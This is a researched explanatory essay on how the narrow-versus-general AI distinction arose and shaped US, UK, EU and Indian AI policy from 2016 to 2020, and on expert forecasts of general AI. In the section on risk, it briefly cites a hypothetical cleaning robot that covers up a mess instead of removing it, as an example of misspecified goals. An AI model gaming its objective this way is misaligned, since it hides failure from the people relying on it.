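# How the distinction between narrow and general AI shaped regulation and arguments about risk

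## What do "narrow AI" and "general AI" mean?

Researchers, and later lawmakers, have sorted artificial intelligence (AI) into narrow AI and general AI by the range of tasks a system can do. Narrow AI does one task or a few related ones. For example, a program that looks for signs of lung disease in chest X-rays may read them better than most doctors but can do nothing else. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007) gave the example of a person who enters a new country and learns its language and customs, which a machine with general intelligence could also do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every domain.

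Between 2016 and 2019, governments used the distinction between narrow and general AI to decide what their AI policies covered, and experts used it to tell the public that alarming scenarios were remote. A good deal of later law and argument about risk starts from this distinction, but the terms were loosely defined from the beginning. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, gives typical definitions. Narrow systems perform specific tasks that would require intelligence in a person, sometimes better than people do, but are "limited in the range of tasks they can perform". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can think, "or at least simulate convincingly", all the intellectual capacities of a human being, and might surpass them. The definition of narrow AI limits only the range of tasks, while the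 definition of AGI also sets a level of performance and, by mentioning both thinking and simulation, raises the old question of whether a machine can have a mind.

### Four properties behind two words

Someone who calls a system narrow or general may be referring to any of four properties: the range of tasks it can do, how well it does them, how much it does without human direction, and whether it has a mind.

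Range and performance are easy to confuse because people usually describe a system's range with a standard of performance in mind. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which rates AI systems on both. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces their definitions of performance as "the depth of an AI system's capabilities" on a given task and of generality as the range of tasks for which the system "reaches a target performance threshold". A system's range therefore depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose a model can attempt a thousand office tasks, and does six hundred as well as a typical employee but only twenty as well as a specialist. It would count as broad if the threshold were a typical employee's performance, but narrow if it were a specialist's.

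Morris and colleagues set their thresholds by comparison with people. "Competent" means the level of the median skilled adult, "expert" the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th and "superhuman" better than everyone, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. Other definitions of AGI set different thresholds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Another definition, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Two people can therefore agree about what every existing system can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

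Autonomy is also distinct from generality. A thermostat runs all winter without supervision but has almost no range, while a chatbot that only answers questions has great range but little autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate axis and do not make it a condition of generality. Others include autonomy in their definitions. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that spread the term AGI, Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program that solves complex problems in many domains and also "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings".

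Tests of what a machine can do don't settle whether it has a mind, that is, whether it understands anything or has experiences. A machine might in principle replace every accountant and pilot without having any thoughts or feelings.

A system can perform very well at one task without being general. DeepMind's AlphaGo excelled at the board game Go but could not play draughts. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the 2017 version won every game it played against leading professionals. That is superhuman play in the ordinary sense, although Morris and colleagues rate AlphaGo one level below "Superhuman", as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

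A chatbot such as ChatGPT has nearly the opposite profile. It can translate a letter, explain a tax rule or write a computer program, though its developers did not build it specifically for any of these tasks. It does some tasks much better than others. In early 2023, ChatGPT wrote fluent essays and working code, but it also invented references and made arithmetic mistakes that a pocket calculator would not. Later models closed many of these gaps, but what they do well or badly still does not match what people find easy or hard. "Narrow" is the wrong word for such a system, and whether "general" is the right one depends on how much weight one gives to the tasks it does worst. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality, objecting that Morris and colleagues had allowed only two, narrow and general.

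### From the General Problem Solver to the Lighthill report

People wanted to build a general machine long before the terms "narrow AI" and "general AI" existed. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) presented the General Problem Solver, which became the best-known early attempt. The program split a goal into subgoals and kept splitting until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. To move three discs, the program set a subgoal of moving the top two out of the way, and to do that it set a subgoal of moving the top one.

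The word "general" in the name referred to this procedure, which stayed the same for every puzzle. People still had to describe each puzzle in a form the program could use. Pennachin and Goertzel credit the program with solving the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. They add that these "are not really general problems", since the program learned nothing from them.

By 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded research in British universities, faced a growing number of applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey the field. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and talking to researchers. The council printed his survey together with several replies. That volume, the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), contains the best-known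 early case against general-purpose AI.

Lighthill divided AI research into three parts: automation for specific practical purposes, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and building robots and programs that mimic human abilities within a toy world such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling. He thought robot-building, which researchers hoped would join the other two into a single science, had mostly disappointed.

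Lighthill's technical argument depended on what he called the combinatorial explosion. When a program searches for a solution by trying combinations, the number of combinations multiplies at every step. With thirty options per step, looking four steps ahead means 810,000 sequences, and looking eight steps ahead means about 656 billion. Faster computers help little, because a machine thirty times as fast can search only one step further. Lighthill found that detailed human knowledge of one particular subject did help. The chess programs of the day had reached the standard of an English county club player by using a scoring formula that people had based on their own understanding of the game. A program named DENDRAL worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory readings fairly well because its makers had built a great deal of chemical knowledge into it.

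Lighthill's verdict divided AI into what later writers would call narrow and general. He found the evidence "to some extent encouraging" about programs for highly specialised problems and "wholly discouraging" about general-purpose programs that mimic human problem-solving over a wide field. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill sided with those who thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems in the twentieth century.

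The replies were sharp. John McCarthy, who had helped to found and name the field of artificial intelligence, remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with it. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made a weightier objection. He argued that the work Lighthill dismissed as a bridge was basic research with its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and he doubted that automation or brain modelling could flourish without it.

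Lighthill was right about the dates, since the century ended without a general-purpose system. But his evidence came from programs whose knowledge people had entered by hand, so it could not show what a program might do if it learned from enormous amounts of data.

Accounts of the damage differ. The editors who later put the report online describe a "massive loss of confidence in AI" that lasted almost a decade in the British academic establishment. The House of Lords committee agreed that scepticism grew but thought it unclear whether research funding fell.

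The commercial successes of the 1980s fitted Lighthill's forecast. They were expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions by following rules of the form "if this occurs, then do that", for example to work out the right dose of an antibiotic. The House of Lords committee cites an estimate that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, were developing or maintaining such systems by the end of the decade. But expert systems had little or no capacity to learn. They were expensive, needed constant updating, and tended to become less accurate as their makers added rules. Enthusiasm faded, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its spending on AI by a third between 1987 and 1989.

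Researchers concluded that working on specific problems brought money and respectability. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, the AI researcher Pei Wang recalls that general-purpose systems became "less taboo (though still far from popular)" only after several decades.

### Searle's strong and weak AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI", which people have confused with narrow and general AI ever since. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let psychologists test hypotheses precisely. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

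Searle accepted weak AI but attacked strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People pass him Chinese characters, and he follows an English rulebook to choose which characters to hand back, based only on the shapes he receives. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding.

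Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but understand no more Chinese than before. Defenders of the reply can insist that a second subsystem inside him understands Chinese, but Searle thought this assumed what was in dispute.

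Searle's distinction was about minds and had no bearing on how many tasks a system could do. The program he criticized, written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, answered questions about simple stories, such as one in which a customer receives a burnt hamburger and storms out of a restaurant without paying. The program was clearly narrow AI, but the claim that it understood the stories was strong AI in Searle's sense. Conversely, a machine that could do every human job without understanding anything would be AGI, and nothing in Searle's argument rules it out.

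### Who coined "AGI" and "narrow AI"

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knew of was in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. They need not be "conscious", he wrote. He used the term in a warning about what such systems could do to warfare. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars, and Gubrud feared a war machine without those limits.

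The term did not spread from Gubrud's use of it. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad, human-level abilities. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use a few years afterwards.

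The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea. Goertzel disliked the term partly because Searle had already given it another meaning, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a label for programs like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kurzweil avoided that label by contrasting strong AI with "narrow AI". Goertzel believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books, but it is unclear who wrote it first.

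The term "narrow AI" came into wider use largely through people who thought the field was working on the wrong thing. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that "the vast bulk of the AI field" was occupied with narrow AI and argued that AGI should be its main subject. Goertzel also thought that decades of progress on narrow programs had brought general intelligence only slightly closer.

Goertzel conceded that his term was imperfect because no real intelligence is totally general, and human intelligence is a poor model of generality. He and Pennachin noted that people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation, because much of human intelligence is specialized for seeing, speaking and dealing with other people. Theorists had described a truly general intelligence mathematically, but it would need more computing power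 than the universe contains. AGI falls somewhere between a chess program and that ideal, and Goertzel admitted that the definition is "kind of a fuzzy" one.

### The picture from fiction

Most people met general AI in stories before they read a definition of it. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) a scientist assembles a creature that learns to speak and read and then turns on its maker. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for artificial workers, who take over human labour and then exterminate humanity. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), plays chess, makes conversation, reads lips and kills most of the crew. In *The Terminator* (1984) a military computer network starts a nuclear war and later sends a humanlike machine back in time to kill the mother of the human resistance's leader before he is born.

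These characters have all four properties at once. HAL can do almost anything, does it superbly, acts on its own decisions, and pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it. An audience has no reason to ask whether a machine could have the first two properties without the others. Lighthill suspected that the same stories influenced scientists. When he wondered why building robots was so popular, he named *Frankenstein* and the homunculus, the artificial man of medieval fantasy. Officials and experts who later assured the public that real AI was narrow were arguing against this fictional image of AI.

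### Foundation models and training compute

Describing systems like ChatGPT requires newer terms. One is "foundation model," which researchers at Stanford University coined in 2021. It means a model that a developer trains on broad data, such as a large part of the text on the internet, and that people can then adapt or simply instruct to do many different tasks. The model gains this range of abilities from its training, without anyone programming each task.

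Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write it as a power of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. A common estimate multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word-pieces in its training text, then multiplies the result by six. For example, a model with 10¹¹ values trained on 10¹³ word-pieces takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can calculate this estimate before training starts.

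## How did governments first use the distinction?

Several governments wrote their first broad AI policies between 2016 and 2019, and they often began by separating narrow AI from general AI. This helped officials decide which risks to deal with first and which systems a policy should cover. In the United States, some legislators also tried to write the distinction into law.

### Priorities in the White House report of 2016

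In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American federal government. The report defined narrow AI mainly by example, as AI for "specific application areas" such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. It defined general AI as "a notional future AI system" whose apparently intelligent behaviour would be at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. Because of the word "apparently", the definition did not depend on whether such a system would have a mind.

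The council saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI because narrow AI was a collection of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods. No single solution could therefore be extended into general intelligence, and decades of attempts had made little progress. The council also warned readers not to assume that a program with one impressive skill would soon acquire others. It recalled that Herbert Simon, co-author of the General Problem Solver, had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

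The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, though it acknowledged that individual estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

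The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the worries were justified. It said the best way to prepare for a dangerous superintelligence was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that existing systems already caused, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities. By this argument, an official who expected general AI in 2030 would do much the same as one who expected it in 2130. If the argument is wrong, whether the worries should affect current policy depends heavily on when general AI is expected.

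The council still paid some attention to general AI. It recommended that a subcommittee watch for milestones, including signs that general AI was approaching, and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to follow progress abroad and wanted companies to tell the government when they expected to reach a milestone. But most of its practical recommendations concerned existing or expected applications of narrow AI.

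The council based its approach to regulation on the product that contained the AI. If a car or an aircraft used AI, it said, officials should first ask whether existing rules for that product dealt with the risk, and adapt those rules if they did not. Its example for aircraft was the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on small drones, which had taken effect that August. The rule let businesses fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds in daylight, at up to 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. The agency planned to relax these limits as it gathered evidence about safety. A regulator can enforce such limits without knowing how general the drone's software is.

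The other example, self-driving cars, fitted the definition of narrow AI less well. The council had listed them as narrow AI, but conceded in its discussion of regulation that nobody could describe the task of driving concisely. A driver has to steer, notice obstacles and cope with a flat tyre, and sometimes has to break a rule, for instance by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a crash. The council wrote that existing narrow programs might handle navigation or some kinds of perception, but perhaps not combining these tasks and deciding which took priority. A self-driving car counted as narrow because all its skills served one application. This was convenient for regulators because one agency usually oversees each application, however many skills it involves.

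### What Congress copied and what it left out

Three U.S. senators, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Edward Markey, tried to write the council's definitions into law. In December 2017 they introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill to create an advisory committee on AI. The committee would have 19 voting members from universities, business, civil society and labour organisations, and would report to the Secretary of Commerce and Congress within 540 days. It would advise on "artificial general intelligence and narrow artificial intelligence", and the bill defined both terms.

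The senators' definition of narrow AI repeated the council's wording, including the same four examples in the same order. For general AI, they kept the phrase "notional future" but raised the standard by comparing machines with people across "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors", where the council had compared them only on cognitive tasks. A machine that could do the job of any accountant or chemist but could not console a grieving friend might meet the council's definition but not the senators'.

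The two definitions would have had little direct effect. The bill listed ten topics for the committee to advise on, including competitiveness, education and opportunities in rural areas, but did not divide them between narrow and general AI. It imposed no duties on developers of either kind, and the committee could revise the definitions.

Lawyers who read the bill disagreed about whether the distinction was worth having. In *Congress Takes Aim at the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Blank Rome supposed that future laws would treat the two kinds of AI differently. The definitions could have mattered only if a later law attached different duties to them. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, called the distinction "nice but unnecessary" on the grounds that general AI was not going to happen any time soon.

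The bill died in the Senate's commerce committee, according to LegiScan's page on the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. Senator Maria Cantwell returned to the idea with another version, which her office summarised in *The FUTURE of AI Act* (2020).

By then Congress had already enacted a definition of AI without the two terms. It did so in August 2018, in section 238 of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, part of the yearly legislation that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a 2026 collection of AI definitions, reproduces the text. It has five overlapping parts:

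- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learn from data;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or physical action;
- systems that their makers designed to think or act like a human;
- techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
- systems that their makers designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots that pursue goals.

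Much of this wording matches the 2017 bill, which had taken much of its own from the council's 2016 report. The phrase "cognitive architectures and neural networks", for example, appears in the report, the bill and the act. The report had summarised a popular textbook that sorted AI systems by whether they think or act, and whether they do so like humans or rationally. Congress therefore kept much of the textbook's classification but dropped the separate definitions of narrow and general AI. It also dropped the bill's mention of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and a remark that the more human-like a system is at its tasks, the more it can be said to use AI.

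Section 238 probably did not need the distinction because its purpose was to organise the Defense Department's work on AI, which included putting a senior official in charge. That official could be responsible for both a target-recognition program and research on general AI without a legal line between them. The definition is also wide enough to cover general AI, since a machine that matched people at every cognitive task would surely count as one that solves tasks requiring human-like cognition. Dalton argues that the definition is too wide. He says it could cover conventional automation and simple statistical models, and that it encourages officials and contractors to label ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige.

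Dalton nevertheless credits the definition with helping the department track its spending on AI and establish the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. The January 2019 update of *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, put the centre's budget at $1.75 billion over six years. The April 2018 version had quoted the definition in the 2017 bill, which the update replaced with the one in section 238. The update still used the terms narrow and general as background, stating that all current AI systems were narrow and that general AI was probably many decades away.

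Congress again left out separate definitions of narrow and general AI when it passed the National AI Initiative Act. The law's definition of AI, in the U.S. Code (2020), covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The same chapter does provide for a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

### How the Lords limited their inquiry

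The British House of Lords committee whose definitions opened this history used them to limit the scope of its own report. In April 2018, after taking evidence from 57 witnesses and 223 written submissions, it said that "artificial intelligence" in the report would mean narrow AI unless otherwise stated. It explained that narrow systems had made the recent progress and were likely to have the greatest impact on people's lives. It reported "little to no progress" in general AI, citing only the written evidence of the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

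The committee members had in mind technology that did specific jobs and was already in use or soon would be. They opened with an imagined ordinary day in which an app picks the best moment to wake someone, software reads a chest X-ray on the spot, a bank's program blocks a suspicious payment, and a supermarket stocks its shelves according to predicted demand. These applications gave the committee plenty to investigate: who controls the data, whether anyone can explain a program's decision, and what happens to workers whose tasks it takes over.

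The Lords wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines and concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This went further than limiting the scope of their inquiry, which alone would not have committed them to a view about what lay outside it. They were ranking risks, much as the White House had done, but unlike the White House, they did not argue that the same policies would serve in either case.

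The committee based its recommendations on how AI was used. Judging by the systems of 2018, it thought AI-specific regulation inappropriate "at this stage" and preferred to leave each sector to its existing regulator, provided that the regulators received enough money and legal power. It also proposed five principles as the basis of a shared ethical framework, which could support regulation later if it proved necessary.

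### Working definitions in Brussels and New Delhi

In December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, published *A Definition of AI*. The group defined a general AI system as one that can perform "most activities that humans can do" and narrow AI systems as those that can perform "one or few specific tasks". It said that all AI systems then in use were narrow.

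These definitions leave a large gap. A system that could do several hundred tasks, but nowhere near most of what people do, would be neither narrow nor general. This caused no trouble in 2018, when the group could classify every deployed system as narrow. For general AI, the group required "most" human activities rather than the American council's full range of cognitive tasks, and it didn't specify how well a machine had to do them.

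The group's list of obstacles to general AI included properties other than range, such as common-sense reasoning, self-awareness and a machine's ability to define its own purpose. Self-awareness concerns the mind and defining one's own purpose concerns autonomy, and a machine might handle a wide range of tasks without either. The experts also called "weak" and "strong" AI older names for narrow and general AI, although Searle had introduced those terms for a question about minds.

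The updated definition that the group recommended included none of this. It covers systems designed by humans that, when given a complex goal, perceive their surroundings, interpret data and decide on the best action. That includes the group's running example, a robot that photographs a floor and vacuums it if it is dirty. It would also include a general system, as long as people gave it its goals. It is less clear whether the definition covers a machine that chose its own purpose, which the group thought general AI would have to do.

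The group wrote the paper as a shared basis for its own ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. It called the paper "a very crude oversimplification" and stated that the paper did not represent an official position of the Commission. The statement that deployed systems were narrow described the technology the experts were discussing. It did not exempt general AI from anything, and no legal duty depended on it.

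India's government think tank, NITI Aayog, made even more limited use of the distinction. A technical primer in its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2018) describes narrow AI as limited to a single task or a set number of tasks and contrasts it with general AI. The strategy was more careful than the European paper to separate this from the contrast between weak and strong AI, which it explained by whether a machine has a conscious mind. It noted that a chatbot might seem to hold a natural conversation with no sense of who it is or why it is talking.

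NITI Aayog's strategy focused on five sectors where it expected AI to benefit society most: healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and infrastructure, and transport. It argued that the government had to lead where private companies would not do enough on their own, and gave farming as the main example. It proposed overseeing AI through data protection rules and regulatory frameworks for particular sectors. None of this depended on the primer's passage about narrow and general AI.

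### Regulation by sector and by use

The distinction reached American regulators most directly in November 2020, when Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told federal agencies how to approach AI in the private sector. His office oversees federal spending and reviews new regulations. His memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), adopted the broad statutory definition of AI from section 238 but said that it "focuses on" narrow AI, a much smaller scope. The office's *DRAFT Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* had the same focus in January 2020.

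Vought defined narrow AI as AI that learns from data how to do specialised tasks, or tasks within a single field. This definition is stricter than the council's and might exclude the expert systems of the 1980s, which were very narrow but learned little or nothing. Like the European experts, Vought treated "weak" as another word for "narrow".

Under the memorandum, agencies were to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. They should compare an AI application with whatever it would replace, and if the application reduced the overall risk, the rules should presumably allow it. Agencies should not hold AI to "an impossibly high standard", and could consider pilot programmes, waivers from existing rules or voluntary guidance for a sector. Vought reasoned that many AI applications "do not necessarily raise novel issues". This is more plausible for a program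 that does one job. For example, a bank's regulator already knows what can go wrong when a bank refuses a loan, and much of that knowledge still applies when software makes the decision.

The distinction influenced this style of regulation indirectly, but governments also had other reasons for choosing it. The American council and Vought both wanted to avoid slowing innovation, and the Lords thought that existing regulators knew their sectors best. NITI Aayog arrived at a plan organised by sector while barely using the distinction. Still, the assumption that AI was narrow made regulation by sector look complete. If every system has one job, officials can assign each system to the agency that already supervises that job, and they don't need an agency for AI as such.

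General AI, by contrast, had almost no place in these arrangements. Vought asked agencies to coordinate and to assess similar AI functions consistently across sectors, which could help with a system that crossed sector boundaries, but he gave no separate guidance on general AI. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official AI documents from eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, China and India, and concluded that none of them addressed AGI. That is too strong if "addressed" means "mentioned", because NITI Aayog had explained the term in India's strategy, which was one of the documents examined. It is closer to the truth as a description of policy, since NITI Aayog built none of its main proposals on general AI, and the White House council, which had considered the subject at more length, had recommended little for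 it beyond monitoring and research.

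## Was "today's AI is only narrow" a good reason not to worry?

Officials gave general AI little attention in their plans partly because experts told them it was not yet worth worrying about. The argument was that existing systems were narrow, that only general AI could threaten humanity, and that it was decades away and people would see it coming. On this view, the public had no reason for alarm and governments could wait. Few people made the whole argument at once, but most of its parts appear in comments, interviews and reports from 2015 to 2018.

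### Who made the argument

In June 2016 the White House asked the public for comments on AI and received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, submitted comments. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces extracts from the submissions that discussed safety and the long term.

Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described it in a recent book. He thought the successes of AlphaGo and of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, had given people the "false perception" that AI already had general, human-level intelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said that AI worked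 well only in specialized domains and that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. Tim Day of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, thought that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood what AI was. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs.

Manuel Beltran of Boeing made the same distinction between narrow and general AI, but as a warning. He called the benefits of narrow AI self-evident and wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

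MIRI quotes an interview with *Wired* that autumn in which President Barack Obama took the reassuring side. He said general AI was still a reasonably long way away, and he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but said that if it took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

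The best-known version came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng told a San Francisco conference that worrying about killer robots was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". A year earlier, in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he had said he saw no realistic path to such a threat from the technology he and others were building.

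Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose first report the White House council cited, also found no reason to see AI as an imminent threat to humankind. Two years later, many witnesses from the field told the House of Lords committee that Hollywood and sensational reporting had made the public's view of AI too negative. The committee was more careful than some of them, and advised the government to explain the risks and build trust rather than promote an entirely positive picture.

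### What the argument corrected

The reassurance corrected a real mistake. A program that is world-class at Go cannot drive a car, but people naturally assume that it could at least cope. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, explained why in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017). Before AI, every intelligent thing that people had met was an animal or a person, and all of these have general intelligence to some degree. Bundy thought a sensible public debate was impossible until people understood this mistake, and he criticized the White House report for not proposing to teach them about it.

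The mistake can also cause harm unrelated to killer robots. Koenig pointed out in a comment for the ACM that people who overrate AI may use it carelessly where it does not belong. A hospital manager who thinks that a program reads X-rays with a doctor's general knowledge will not think to ask what happens when the hospital buys a different scanner.

But showing that real AI is unlike HAL 9000 addresses only the fear of a machine like HAL. Several of the reassurances mistakenly treated the fear of AI as a fear that machines would become sentient. Day wrote that the idea of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient. Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years.

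Nate Soares of MIRI had already rejected this description in his comment to the White House. He wrote that researchers who worried about the long term did not expect consciousness to emerge and rebel. They expected a system to pursue its programmed goal "all too well" when that goal was not quite what its makers had intended. In another comment, Alex Kozak of X, the Google research company, gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. The robot needs neither feelings nor general intelligence to do this. How much harm such a fault could do depends on what the system can do and what people let it control. The AAAI, in its comment, called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering and warned that automated systems such as high-speed trading programs could act too fast and too widely for people to oversee.

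### How far away was general AI?

The White House council supported its claim that general AI was at least decades away by pointing to earlier optimistic predictions that had failed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, later made this case at more length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She recalls that Herbert Simon declared in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and that several carmakers promised self-driving cars for 2020.

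Mitchell traced such predictions partly to the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. People had said this of Deep Blue, Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She also explained that narrow success might not lead to general intelligence, because a program can score well on a reading test without learning to read. It can pick up statistical patterns in the questions, then fail as soon as the patterns change. Such a program lacks common sense, and nobody knew how to supply it.

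This is a good objection to concluding from AlphaGo that general AI was close, but it does not show that general AI was far away. Mitchell's main complaint was that researchers understood intelligence too poorly to predict when machines would have it, which undermines a prediction of "not for decades" just as much. One of her examples, GPT-3, is also less convincing now, because its successors did acquire a very wide range of abilities. She expected the cycle of boom and bust to continue, but there had not been another bust by late 2026.

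The council also cited a survey whose results were less comforting than the council's own conclusion. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people replied. They asked when a machine would exist that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

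Holdren and Smith's covering letter had called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before late 2036. A straight line between the survey's median answers for 2022 and 2040 gives a chance of about 41% by 2036. The 29 respondents who were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI gave even odds by 2050, and the same method puts their estimate for 2036 at a little under 30%.

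The council had some grounds for discounting the survey. Its definition of general AI was stricter than the survey's, requiring the full range of cognitive tasks. The sample was also lopsided. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only those 29 respondents were leading experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and might be predisposed to expect it early. But even the leading experts' answers don't amount to "very unlikely". The council's summary also left out the survey's answers about risk. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that such machines would be bad for humanity in the long run, including 18% for an existential catastrophe. The leading experts gave 21% and 8%.

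Others have since repeated the exercise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. In November the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published new estimates by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

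| Source | Date of forecast | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | Reach human-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2060 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2060 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | The same | 50% by 2047 |
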